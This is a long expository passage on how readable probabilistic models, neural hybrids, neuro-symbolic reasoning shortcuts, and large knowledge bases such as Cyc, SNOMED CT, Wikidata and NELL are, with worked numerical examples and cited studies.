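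Finding the most probable complete state becomes easy if the circuit is also deterministic, which means that for any complete state, at most one child of each sum node gives it a probability above zero. *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (2026) calls this kind of constraint "highly restrictive", because it limits what a circuit can represent. Finding the most probable state of only some variables requires a version of determinism specific to those variables. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (2021) points out that this is infeasible when people want to query many different sets of variables.

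The last question in the table asks for a sufficient reason, a set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts turn out to be. Sufficient reasons can be much harder to find than contrastive reasons, which are sets of facts whose change could reverse the decision. For a decision tree, a computer can find the smallest contrastive reason quickly, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, according to results reviewed in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, found a similar difference for a broader class of models.

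Scores for individual facts can be hard to compute too. SHAP, a popular method, scores each fact by its influence on a prediction. According to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), exact SHAP scores are intractable to compute when the facts follow a naive Bayes model, in which they are independent given the class. The small circuit has this form if we treat Z as the class.

### Checking claims and finding sufficient evidence

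Exact answers are still useful to someone who has a specific claim to check. Suppose a circuit models loan applications, and a rule says that the approval rates of two groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points. A computer can calculate both rates under the model, with no sampling error. A neural network trained only to predict approval from a complete application couldn't do this alone, because it has no model of how the applicants' other details vary.

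A circuit can also show whether a few facts are enough for a prediction. Suppose we add a leaf for a third variable, W, to each component of the original circuit, giving W a probability of 0.7 in component 1 and 0.6 in component 2. A program predicts Y whenever Y's probability is above 0.7.

| Known facts | Probability of Y |
|---|---|
| X and W both true | 0.74 |
| X true, W false | 0.72 |
| X true, W unknown | 0.74 |
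| W true, X unknown | 0.62 |

X is sufficient for the prediction because Y stays above 0.7 whatever value W takes, but W is not sufficient. A reader learns this without knowing what Z stands for.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, use the same idea for larger models. For each small set of facts, they calculate the expected prediction, which is the average prediction over all the values the missing facts might have, weighted by their probabilities. When the same circuit supplies both the predictions and these probabilities, each calculation is quick. It also puts a lower limit on the chance that the decision stays the same:

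chance of same decision > (E − T) / (U − T)

E is the expected prediction, T is the decision threshold, and U is the highest prediction the missing facts could produce. If E is 0.9, T is 0.5 and U is 1, the probability that the decision stays the same is above 0.8. There can be far too many sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues search only the most promising ones and may miss the best.

Even a correct explanation can be too long to use. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) warns that formal explanations may exceed "the cognitive limits of human decision makers". People also can't learn a whole model by querying it with every possible set of evidence. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which can be true, false or unknown, there are 3²⁰ sets, or about 3.5 billion. People have to know what to ask, and from an exact answer they learn only what the model implies,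 which may be wrong about the world.

### A medical network with names but no exact answers

The QMR-DT network has the opposite problem. It is a Bayesian network for diagnosis, based on statistics and expert knowledge. One layer contains about 600 diseases, and the other contains about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. Every node has a name. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (2013), which dates from 1990, counted 40,740 arrows in the network at the time, or about ten diseases for each finding. A doctor can look at any arrow and judge whether that disease causes that finding.

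Noisy-OR, the rule for combining diseases, is also easy to understand. If one disease alone would cause a cough with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5, then both fail to cause it with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient with both diseases therefore has a cough with probability 0.9, ignoring other causes.

Inference is easy when findings are negative. The probability of no cough is a product with one factor for each disease, so the computer can update each disease separately. The probability of a cough is 1 minus that product. This expression has two terms, so multiplying out the expressions for k positive findings gives 2ᵏ terms, or about a million for 20 findings and 69 billion for 36.

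In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011, first published in 1999), Jaakkola and Jordan studied a set of difficult cases with a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61. They estimated that the best exact method would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more findings per case in the same time.

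Jaakkola and Jordan therefore developed an approximate method, and other researchers train neural networks to approximate inference. But when an approximate diagnosis is wrong, the fault may lie in the diagnostic network's numbers or in the approximation, and a doctor can't tell which by reading the network. When a circuit answers a query exactly, approximation can't have caused an error, but the number that needs correcting may belong to a sum node whose meaning nobody knows.

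## How much opacity do neural components bring back?

How much readability a probabilistic model loses when a neural network is added depends on whether the network speeds up inference or replaces a hand-written likelihood. Exact inference in QMR-DT was too slow for the hardest cases, but a trained network can give an approximate answer in a single pass. Hand-written likelihoods are often too crude. For example, AXIOM's rule for how an object produces pixels works for shapes of one colour, but it would fail on a dog's fur.

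### The variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder (VAE) uses networks for both jobs. The decoder takes the latent variables z and gives the probability of an observation x, so it serves as the likelihood p(x | z). The encoder takes an observation and returns an approximate posterior, q(z | x). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced this design to avoid a slow iterative search for each new observation. Using a trained network in place of that search is called amortized inference.

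For each observation, training tries to raise the following quantity, in the form that *Towards a Neural Statistician* (2016) gives:

L = E[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over values of z drawn from the encoder's guess. The first term is high if the decoder, given those values, assigns a high probability to the actual image. The second term penalises guesses that differ from the prior, which discourages storing extra detail in z. L is the negative of the variational free energy that active-inference agents minimise. It is lower than ln p(x) by the KL divergence between the encoder's guess and the true posterior, which is called the inference gap.

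A neural decoder makes the model itself opaque because, as with learned renderers, the images don't determine what each latent variable means. A neural encoder adds less opacity if people wrote the rest of the model. For example, someone could keep the five-line sprinkler program and train an encoder on days it generates to estimate the probability of rain. The program would stay readable, and a person could still work out the correct probability from it. But nobody could follow how the encoder reached its estimate, which might be wrong.

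### The amortization gap

An encoder's guess at the posterior can be wrong for two reasons. Its format may be too simple, for example if it can only return a bell curve and the true posterior has two peaks. This error is called the approximation gap. The encoder may also return a worse guess than the best one its format allows, and this extra error is called the amortization gap.

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measured both by searching separately for the best guess for each image. The table gives the results in nats, the units of natural logarithms, for encoders that return a simple bell curve for each latent variable.

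| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

For the digits, the total gap of 2.77 nats means that the encoder typically assigned its guesses about 16 times (e^2.77) the probability that the model did. A more flexible format cut the approximation gap for photographs to 1.60 but left an amortization gap of 42.12. A larger encoder lowered the amortization gap for clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. In one example with only two latent variables, the encoder's guess barely overlapped with the true posterior.

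These figures come from small networks and are now mainly of historical interest, but the distinction is still useful. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests starting from the encoder's guess and refining it for each data point, but *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too powerful an encoder makes a VAE overfit its training data. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) applies the same distinction to models of sequences, and lists encoders that receive only part of the data and so can't account for the rest, however well they are trained.

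Cremer and colleagues also found that the decoder adapts to the encoder. The best simple guess was only 1.43 nats from the true posterior in a digit model trained with simple guesses, but 24.6 nats away in one trained with flexible guesses. So if a network learns the model and the inference together, the limits of the inference shape the model. This doesn't happen to a sprinkler program that a person has written and left unchanged.

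### When the agent trusts the guess

Suppose a robot hangs out the washing unless it believes that rain is more likely than not. The pavement is wet and the sprinkler is on, so the sprinkler program gives a 0.2 probability of rain. A badly trained encoder has learned little more than that wet pavements go with rain, and returns 0.9. If the robot acts on this guess, it keeps the washing indoors. Someone who had read the program and correctly worked out its answer would have wrongly expected the robot to hang the washing out.

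The robot can avoid this mistake by treating the encoder's output as a set of proposals. In importance sampling, the program draws many explanations from the encoder and gives each one the weight

w = p(x, z) / q(z | x)

The numerator is the explicit model's probability for the explanation together with the evidence. The denominator corrects for how often the encoder proposes it. With 1,000 proposals, the calculation would typically be:

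| Explanation | Proposals | Model's probability | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 900 | 0.06 | 0.06/0.9 = 0.067 | 60 |
| No rain | 100 | 0.24 | 0.24/0.1 = 2.4 | 240 |

The probability of rain is then 60/300 = 0.2, as the model requires, even though the encoder was badly wrong. A person can check each weight against the program without knowing anything about the encoder.

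Sequential Monte Carlo extends this method to events that unfold over time. The program keeps many explanations at once, and a network can propose how each one continues. After each new observation, the program uses the explicit model to weight the explanations, then copies those with high weights and drops most of those with low weights. 3DP3 used a network in a similar way, starting its search from DenseFusion's estimates.

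### Explanations that the network never proposes

Weighing works only if the right explanation is among the proposals. Suppose the encoder gives "no rain" a probability of 0.001. In about 82% of runs with 200 proposals, every proposal will be "rain", and the estimated probability of rain will be 1. If "no rain" comes up once, its weight of 240 outweighs all the others combined, and the estimate falls to about 0.05. The correct probability is still 0.2, but the program would need many more proposals to estimate it reliably.

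The runs that never propose "no rain" appear to have worked, because all their weights are equal. Cremer and colleagues note that the spread of the weights, a common check on importance sampling, can mislead when the proposals miss an important part of the posterior. Someone reading the weights would see why each proposed explanation scored as it did but would get no hint of what was missing.

*Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Boyeau and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. Standard VAE training tends to produce guesses that are too narrow, which makes them poor sources of proposals. The number of proposals that is enough for a good estimate also grows exponentially with the mismatch between the posterior and the guess, by a factor of about 22,000 for every ten nats.

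In a simulated test with known answers, the standard VAE's estimates of a probability were off by 0.103 on average, and weighing its guesses helped little. Versions trained with other objectives had average errors of 0.030 to 0.043. The best results came from learning several encoders for the same model and combining their proposals with some from the prior. The prior is a useful safeguard in the rain example because, if half the proposals come from it, about 40% will be "no rain", even with the bad encoder. It helps much less with a photograph, because a randomly generated scene almost never resembles the one pictured.

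The explicit model must also be trustworthy. If a network learned the likelihood, an explanation's weight only shows whether it fits a model that nobody can read. Lopez and colleagues add that even perfect inference can lead to bad decisions if the learned model differs from the process that produced the data.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic systems use networks to recognise named concepts in an image, and hand-written rules to derive an answer from the concepts. DeepProbLog, a well-known example, calculates the probability of an answer y for an image x as

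p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x)

where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts c. The network supplies p(c | x) and the rules supply p(y | c). DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a probabilistic circuit, so the reasoning is exact. But training usually provides only the right answers, because labelling every concept is expensive.

This leaves room for reasoning shortcuts, the term *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses for cases where a system fits the training answers as well as possible but gets the concepts wrong. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives a very simple example. The system sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and has to calculate their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that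 reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would still get every answer right.

| Digits in the image | Correct answer | What the network reads | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right even though the concepts "0" and "1" are swapped. More images wouldn't help, because the table already covers all the cases. This is like label switching in the model of birds' beaks, except that the groups there had only numbers. Here the program already contains the names "0" and "1", so a reader has no reason to suspect a swap.

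With three digits, the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. If the same network reads each digit separately, swapping 0 and 1 no longer works, because it turns 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1 and changes the answer. But a network that reads all three digits together can mistake any combination for another with the same answer. Each answer has four combinations, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways of reading the digits get every answer right, and only one of them also gets every digit right.

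### How common are reasoning shortcuts?

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system, including DeepProbLog, on the three-digit task and on adding two handwritten digits. They kept training until they had 30 runs of each that gave almost perfect answers. All of these runs learned shortcuts in the three-digit task. In the addition task, 83% to 100% did, even though the training data included every pair of digits. When a single network read each digit separately, no runs learned shortcuts in either task. In the addition task, for example, two 4s must sum to 8, so a network that reads both digits the same way must read each as a 4.

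That remedy failed when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs. The systems scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 for their answers but less than 1 for their concepts. In theory, labelling the 4s and 9s should have ruled out every shortcut, but with these labels alone, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1. It reached 88 when the researchers also encouraged the network to use all the digits equally often, but the same combination raised another system's score only to 42.

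Training on two tasks at once can work very well, because the second task can rule out misreadings that fit the first. In one test, the system saw only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Reading the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gives the right sums for all three pairs, but it gives a wrong product, because 0 × 2 = 0 becomes 1 × 1 = 1. Systems trained on addition alone had concept scores of about 0, while systems trained on both tasks scored 98 to nearly 100. The difficulty is finding a second task that separates the concepts.

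Shortcuts also appear with real images. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on about 16,000 pictures from car cameras, with rules such as stopping for a red light or a pedestrian. Because both rules lead to the same decision, a system can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still make the right decisions in training. DeepProbLog scored 71 for its decisions and 39 for its concepts. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to 61 but lowered the decision score to 68.

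Someone reading such a system would see a correct rule and a correct decision, but the explanation would be "red light" when the picture showed a pedestrian. If the same concepts were reused in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive at the pedestrian. When Bortolotti and colleagues tested this change of rules in simulated traffic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Ordinary neural networks also had poor concepts, and the score of one fell from 0.93 to 0.47, so replacing the explicit rules with a network doesn't solve the problem.

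Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that shortcuts can also undermine formal verification. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians shows only that it stops when the variable named "pedestrian" is true, and that variable may detect something else. They write that it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications, and that preventing them without expensive labelling is an open problem.

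Researchers can at least look for shortcuts before training. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program that counts them from the rules and the available examples. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) searches for them exhaustively and then adds rules until none remain. In the two-digit exclusive-or task, adding a rule that checks whether both digits are 1 would be enough to remove the shortcut, because the network that swaps 0 and 1 would output yes for 0, 0.

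### From mostly explicit to mostly neural

Current hybrids range from explicit models with minor neural components to neural networks that people can query as if they were explicit models. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (Kotar, Lee et al., 2025) introduces the clearest example of the second kind, Probabilistic Structure Integration (PSI).

| System | What people wrote | What networks do | What a person can read |
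|---|---|---|---|
| 3DP3 | Renderer, prior and likelihood | Suggest where to start the search | The scene and the reason for its score |
| DeepProbLog | Rules and names of concepts | Recognise the concepts | The rules, and the concepts if they pass a check |
| Active-inference agents with neural parts | The objective and the roles of the variables | Predict observations or changes of state | Each plan's expected reward and information gain |
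| DreamerV3 | The division into encoder, latent state and predictors | Nearly everything else | Predicted rewards and images |
| PSI | The format of the data and the queries | Make all the predictions | Answers to the queries |

In an active-inference agent with neural parts, a person may be able to see that a plan scored well because of its expected information gain. But if a network learned the states, it may be unclear what that information is about. Similarly, DreamerV3's decoder can turn an imagined future into images, but the agent acts on the latent state, which may contain details the images leave out.

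PSI is a neural network with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3 million video clips. It divides each frame into small patches. Given any set of patches, it predicts a probability distribution for any other patch, much as a graphical model does for any variable given any others. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026) describe a successor in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*. They explain that they use a neural network because graphical models have historically been difficult to learn.

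People can get familiar quantities, such as motion and object outlines, from PSI by comparing its predictions. To find where a point moves, a program adds a faint dot to one frame and looks for the patch in the next frame whose predicted distribution changes most. To find an object, it nudges one patch and records what moves with it. The successor averages over eight such nudges. On a test of finding movable objects, PSI's outlines had an average overlap of 0.65 with the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for SAM, a well-known segmentation model.

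Kotar and colleagues then feed the extracted motion back into training, so that PSI can predict motion first and the image second. Adding this quantity, which people can understand, cut the error on one set of videos from 307 to 173. The names are also fairly reliable, because the procedure for extracting motion defines what "motion" means. But the names describe PSI's outputs, and nobody can trace how the network computes them.

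PSI also lacks some guarantees that a real graphical model provides. In the small circuit with X and Y, P(X) × P(Y given X) and P(Y) × P(X given Y) must be equal, and both are 0.456. PSI estimates each probability separately, so two such products may differ. The same could happen in Scientist AI, a safety proposal in which a network estimates the probabilities of hypotheses written in natural language.

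PSI's queries also don't always distinguish observing a change from causing it. Kotar and colleagues describe moving a patch as an intervention, but the network treats the moved patch as observed evidence. If a leaf has moved in the next frame, that suggests wind, so the network may predict that the other leaves move too. Moving the leaf by hand would leave the others still. In the sprinkler graph, a person can represent an intervention by deleting an arrow, but PSI has no arrows.

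## Do very large hand-written knowledge bases remain readable?

Large knowledge bases show how size alone affects readability, because they can work without neural networks and people chose the names in them. A knowledge base is a store of separate statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", that programs can search and reason from. The most ambitious one is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense. Lenat's team wrote down millions of facts like the colour of tires. Steven Byrnes has asked whether such facts belong in an AI's source code.

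### How Cyc works

Each statement in Cyc is an assertion in a logical language called CycL. "People love their children" looks roughly like this:

for all x and y: person(x) and parent(x, y) → loves(x, y)

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains that almost all of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. For example, teachers usually sit down at work, but gym teachers are an exception, and a particular gym teacher may be an exception to that. When rules conflict, Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and tends to prefer the more specific arguments.

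Assertions in Cyc hold within contexts, which its builders call microtheories. Cyc can therefore name several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real-world context without contradicting itself. It has about 10,000 named contexts. Contexts also keep assertions short, since a rule in the context for 2023 doesn't have to begin with "in the year 2023".

A general theorem prover could in principle derive everything that follows from the assertions, but it is far too slow. Cyc instead has over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, many with their own copies of the knowledge in a more convenient form. One stores every chain of "is located in" links in advance, so it can look up in a single step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another solves quadratic equations. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the general prover and timed out,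 and the team switched it off around 2013.

This makes Cyc's conclusions harder to predict from its assertions. A reader may correctly work out that a conclusion follows, but Cyc won't reach it if none of its special-purpose reasoners can derive it in the time allowed.

### How long would it take to read Cyc?

Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a history of the project, describes Cyc as having 30 million rules, built with $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, or about $7 and eight working minutes per rule. PlanetKR's obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, puts the number of rules at more than 25 million.

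At ten seconds each, 25 million assertions would take about 69,000 hours to read, or 35 working years of 2,000 hours. Liu's figure of 30 million would take 83,000 hours, or 42 working years. Ten seconds is enough to understand "animals have heads", but not to think of the exceptions. Someone who read each assertion once would also miss many conflicts between them, since 30 million assertions form about 450 trillion pairs.

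Cyc would be even larger if its builders hadn't generalised. They wrote a single rule, which a person can read in seconds, that treats any two kinds of living thing as separate unless one is a subtype of the other. Without it, they would have needed a separate rule for each pair, such as moose and mouse, which is on the order of a hundred million rules for the 10,000 most common kinds.

But the same generality produces far more conclusions than anyone could read. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could derive tens of billions of new statements in one step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions in a few more steps.

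### Clear entries, wrong conclusions

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. In plain English, the argument is:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
2. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows about the accomplishment.
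4. An accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy.
5. Happy people smile, so the person is smiling.

If the girl is walking towards an open staircase, the parent is probably alarmed, yet every rule still looks reasonable and the same conclusion still follows from them. The system needs another rule, about danger to people you love, and a reason to give it priority. Cyc may well have both. But someone checking only the original rules, one at a time, would approve them all without noticing that the other rule was missing.

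Errors can also accumulate over long arguments, as Lenat and Marcus acknowledge. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a hundred-step argument is right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Cyc often produces arguments of that length, although many of the steps may be certain.

*WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a chain of links in Wikidata, a knowledge base that anyone can edit, made "film" a kind of "condition". One of those links made "video work" a kind of "video recording". This seems correct if a video recording is something you can watch, but Wikidata described it as a technique for recording, copying and broadcasting moving images. The familiar name made the error hard to notice, much as McDermott had warned.

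Reading the descriptions in a knowledge base can expose some mistakes, but a chain of links can be wrong even when each link looks correct. Peng and colleagues used three language models to check Wikidata's links one by one. The models accepted "book" as a kind of "communications media", which is reasonable, but further links still made a book a kind of "state". A Wikidata class has an average of 75 paths to the top of the hierarchy, so checking every path by hand would be a huge task.

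### Errors in a medical vocabulary

SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for medical records, is much smaller than Cyc. Its September 2023 US edition had 370,014 concepts, so one person could read their names in about half a working year. Specialists maintain it, and hospitals and researchers use it to find patients.

Audits have still found many errors. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies*, a review of this work, reports that auditors of the 2004 edition's specimen section found errors in 10.7% of concepts in small groups and 6.8% of the others. In the procedure section, the rates were 15.4% and 8.8%. For *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology*, experts examined 192 concepts about the eye and vision and found relationships missing from 44% of those in the most general group and 25% of the rest.

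Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how missing "is a" links affect searches. For each of 407 links that experts had confirmed were missing, they searched the records of about 7 million patients with the link added and without it.

| Missing link | Patients found | Patients found with the link added |
|---|---|---|
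| Osteoarthritis of the knee is arthritis of the knee | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Toxic metabolic encephalopathy is toxic encephalopathy | 67,908 | 192,904 |
| An infected traumatic blister of the trunk is a traumatic blister | 29,808 | 29,885 |

Because of one missing link, a search for patients with arthritis of the knee would have missed 93% of them, while the missing link for blisters made almost no difference. The entries don't show which gap matters more. Wrong links can be just as damaging. Because of one wrong link, a search for disturbances in the content of thought returned 212,681 patients, and only 8 remained when the researchers removed the link.

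These 407 gaps are probably a small share of the total. In earlier work, the team's software suggested 3,228 missing links, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100, so about 2,900 of the suggested links were probably real gaps.

Experts don't always agree on what is wrong with an entry. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* reports possible problems in 38 of 58 Canadian additions to the SNOMED vocabulary. When three reviewers classified ten of these cases, they agreed completely on only six.

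### Inconsistencies in Wikidata

Wikidata had over 120 million entries by 2025. Its hierarchy uses separate links for instances and subclasses. Lassie is an instance of "dog", while "dog" is a subclass of "mammal". Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, checked these links in five random samples of 100 entries from each of six subject areas. In most areas, at least 40% of the entries had a structural error, and in areas such as genetics and geography the share was between 80% and nearly 100%.

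These rates depend on a very strict standard. Zhao and Takeda count any entry that mixes the two roles as an error, even though they accept that some real concepts have several sides. So these rates don't mean that 40% of what Wikidata records about the world is false.

Peng and colleagues also counted about 6 million violations of Wikidata's rules on which kinds of thing can have which properties. Sometimes the rule is wrong, as when Wikidata flagged the correct statement that Max, an animal actor, is known for the film *The Mask*, because the rule didn't allow for animals like Max. Wikidata's class hierarchy had 4.2 million classes, 93% of which had no instances, and 36 loops, in which a class is indirectly a subclass of itself.

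### Finding the entry at fault

People can correct a mistake in a very large knowledge base without reading all of it. Cyc records every step of an argument and the source of every fact and rule it used, so someone who gets a wrong answer about the smiling parent can read five or six rules instead of 30 million. When an author adds an assertion, a tool flags existing knowledge that seems to contradict it. Often both statements are right in different contexts, and the author can put them in separate contexts.

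Lenat and Marcus argue that this makes Cyc suitable for work where mistakes have serious consequences. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of causes that could explain a statistical link between a genetic mutation and a disease. One chain of about ten steps ran from a mutation to early osteoporosis. Such chains also led to predictions that researchers could check in the patient database, such as slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another project with the clinic, in which the system was meant to select patients for studies and give its reasoning for each one.

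This is a good case for traceability, but it comes from Cyc's founder, Lenat, and a co-author who shares his criticism of language models. They report no error rate for Cyc's answers. The company behind Cyc has never released the full knowledge base, so outsiders can't audit it as they have audited Wikidata. Lenat's larger ambition was general intelligence, and Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of it in Cyc, though Cyc's arguments could still be easy to follow.

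The best independent evidence for repair comes from Wikidata. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) searched for entries that belong to two classes declared disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. They found 10,037,375 violations. They then looked for the most general class responsible for each group of violations, which they call a culprit. For instance, "bow" was classed under both "gun" and "draft weapon", so its 26 subclasses inherited the contradiction.

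There were only 14,480 culprits, which one person could examine in about seven months at five minutes each. A single mistake caused 10,656 of them. Wikidata used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and for the physical molecule. Doğan and Patel-Schneider calculated that removing the links that made "gene" abstract would clear all 10,656, though they had not yet made the change.

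Machines can only check for contradictions that someone has written a rule for. The search for contradictions relied on 758 statements about disjoint classes, in a hierarchy with millions of classes. A missing link usually contradicts nothing, so such a check would not have found the gap in the search for arthritis of the knee. Hao and colleagues' programs found such gaps in other ways, such as by comparing the words in concept names, and experts still had to confirm them. Repairs also take time. The 2023 edition had fixed 368 of 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in editions from 2015 to 2022.

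Shrinking a knowledge base can also make it easier to read. Peng and colleagues used language models to check each link between classes in Wikidata in both directions. If A was a kind of B and B was also a kind of A, they merged the two classes. If neither was true, they generally cut the link. Together with other pruning, this reduced 4.2 million classes to about 35,000 and the average number of paths from a class to the top of the hierarchy from 75 to 5. The smaller version did about as well as the original on most of the tasks they tried, so much of Wikidata's complexity was unnecessary for those tasks. But they also removed some useful classes, including certain types of chemicals.

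### When the knowledge base extends itself

Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading once it knew enough, but according to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which quotes Liu's summary, this never happened. NELL, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, began reading the web in January 2010 with very little knowledge. People gave it 123 categories, such as "city", and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. It looked for phrases that occurred with the examples, such as "mayor of X", and used these phrases to find more examples.

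One part of NELL estimated the probability that a new statement was true as 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of accepted phrases that supported it. Four phrases gave 0.94, above the 0.9 needed to accept a statement without support from another part of the system. This formula treats each phrase as independent evidence, but one wrong statement can produce several bad phrases.

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues had people check 100 randomly chosen statements from each third of the first 66 rounds of learning (*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, 2010).

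| Rounds | Statements added | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

About 63,000 of the 242,453 statements were therefore wrong, and this version of NELL never withdrew a statement once it had accepted it. A New York Times report, reproduced on the blog Moral Machines (2010), explains how one series of errors began. NELL classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods after reading "I deleted my Internet cookies". It then read "I deleted my files" and classified files as probably baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, corrected the entry about cookies and restarted the learning. The team had begun to scan each category and relation for about five minutes every two weeks.

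*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that NELL had about 120 million statements, each with a source and a confidence score. NELL could remove old mistakes, but many incorrect statements remained.

NELL shows that a learned model can keep its entries separate and traceable as it grows. But Tom Mitchell could spot its mistake of classifying files as baked goods because a person had named that category in advance and everyone knows what belongs in it. If an algorithm had invented the category from pixels, a reader might still trace an answer to a specific entry without being able to tell whether the entry was wrong.

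The knowledge bases also had a simpler task than most learned world models. They store statements about things that people already have words for, and none of them has to predict the next frame of a video. We therefore can't use their error rates to estimate how accurate a learned model would be. They do suggest that names alone won't make a model with millions of parts easy to check, and that a person who wants to repair one needs a record of which parts produced each answer.

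## Could anyone read a predictive-coding model the size of a cortex?

People chose the names used in Cyc's 30 million rules, but a model that learned as much about the world as a person does could have far more parts, with no names. Predictive coding, a theory of how the cortex perceives and learns, suggests what such a model might look like, and some researchers use it to train artificial networks. In the original theory, every unit has a known function, but nobody decides in advance what it will represent.

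### Beliefs and errors

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed the best-known predictive-coding model in 1999 to explain the behaviour of cells in the visual cortex. It is a generative model with several levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the lowest level predicts the image itself. The difference between the predicted and actual activity, called the prediction error, passes up to the higher level, which uses it to correct its estimate.

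A single unit is enough to show how the activity settles. Suppose the unit holds a belief r about the cause of an input of 2. Its weight is 1, so it predicts an input of 1 × r. The level above expects r to be 0, which is the prior mean. If the input and the prior both have a variance of 1, the unit looks for the value of r that minimises the energy

E = ½(2 − r)² + ½(r − 0)²

E is 2 both at r = 0, where the belief fits the prior perfectly but the input badly, and at r = 2, where it fits the input perfectly but the prior badly. E is lowest at r = 1, where it is 1. If the unit starts at r = 0 and each step is a quarter of the difference between the two errors, r goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. It settles at 1, where the error between the input and the prediction and the error between the belief and the prior are both 1.

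In this simple case, 1 is also the exact posterior mean. A vaguer prior would have less influence. With a prior variance of 3, the belief would settle at 1.5, leaving an error of only 0.5.

Learning then changes the weight in proportion to the error times the belief. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 1 to 1.1, and the same input will leave an error of about 0.9 next time. Both steps use only quantities found at the unit and its neighbours. Many neuroscientists therefore find this rule more plausible for a brain than backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, which carries errors back from the output through each layer in turn.

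### What the roles leave open

A person inspecting a predictive-coding network knows more than someone inspecting an ordinary neural network, because each unit represents either a belief or an error, and the weights attached to a belief specify what it predicts.

Rao and Ballard trained a small network on patches of five natural images and plotted the weights of its units as pictures. At the first level, the pictures looked like edges and bars at various angles. At the second level, they looked like combinations of those edges, and most of the combinations have no obvious name.

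The error units' behavior is easy to explain. When a short bar grew longer than the patch of image that the first-level error units covered, 28 of the 32 units cut their response by more than half. The second level predicts long bars better because a short bar in a natural image is usually part of a longer one. With the predictions from above switched off, only 5 units still cut their response this much. An active error unit therefore means that the level above predicted its input poorly. But each error concerns a particular belief, and if nobody knows what belief 17 is about, an error in belief 17 is just as obscure.

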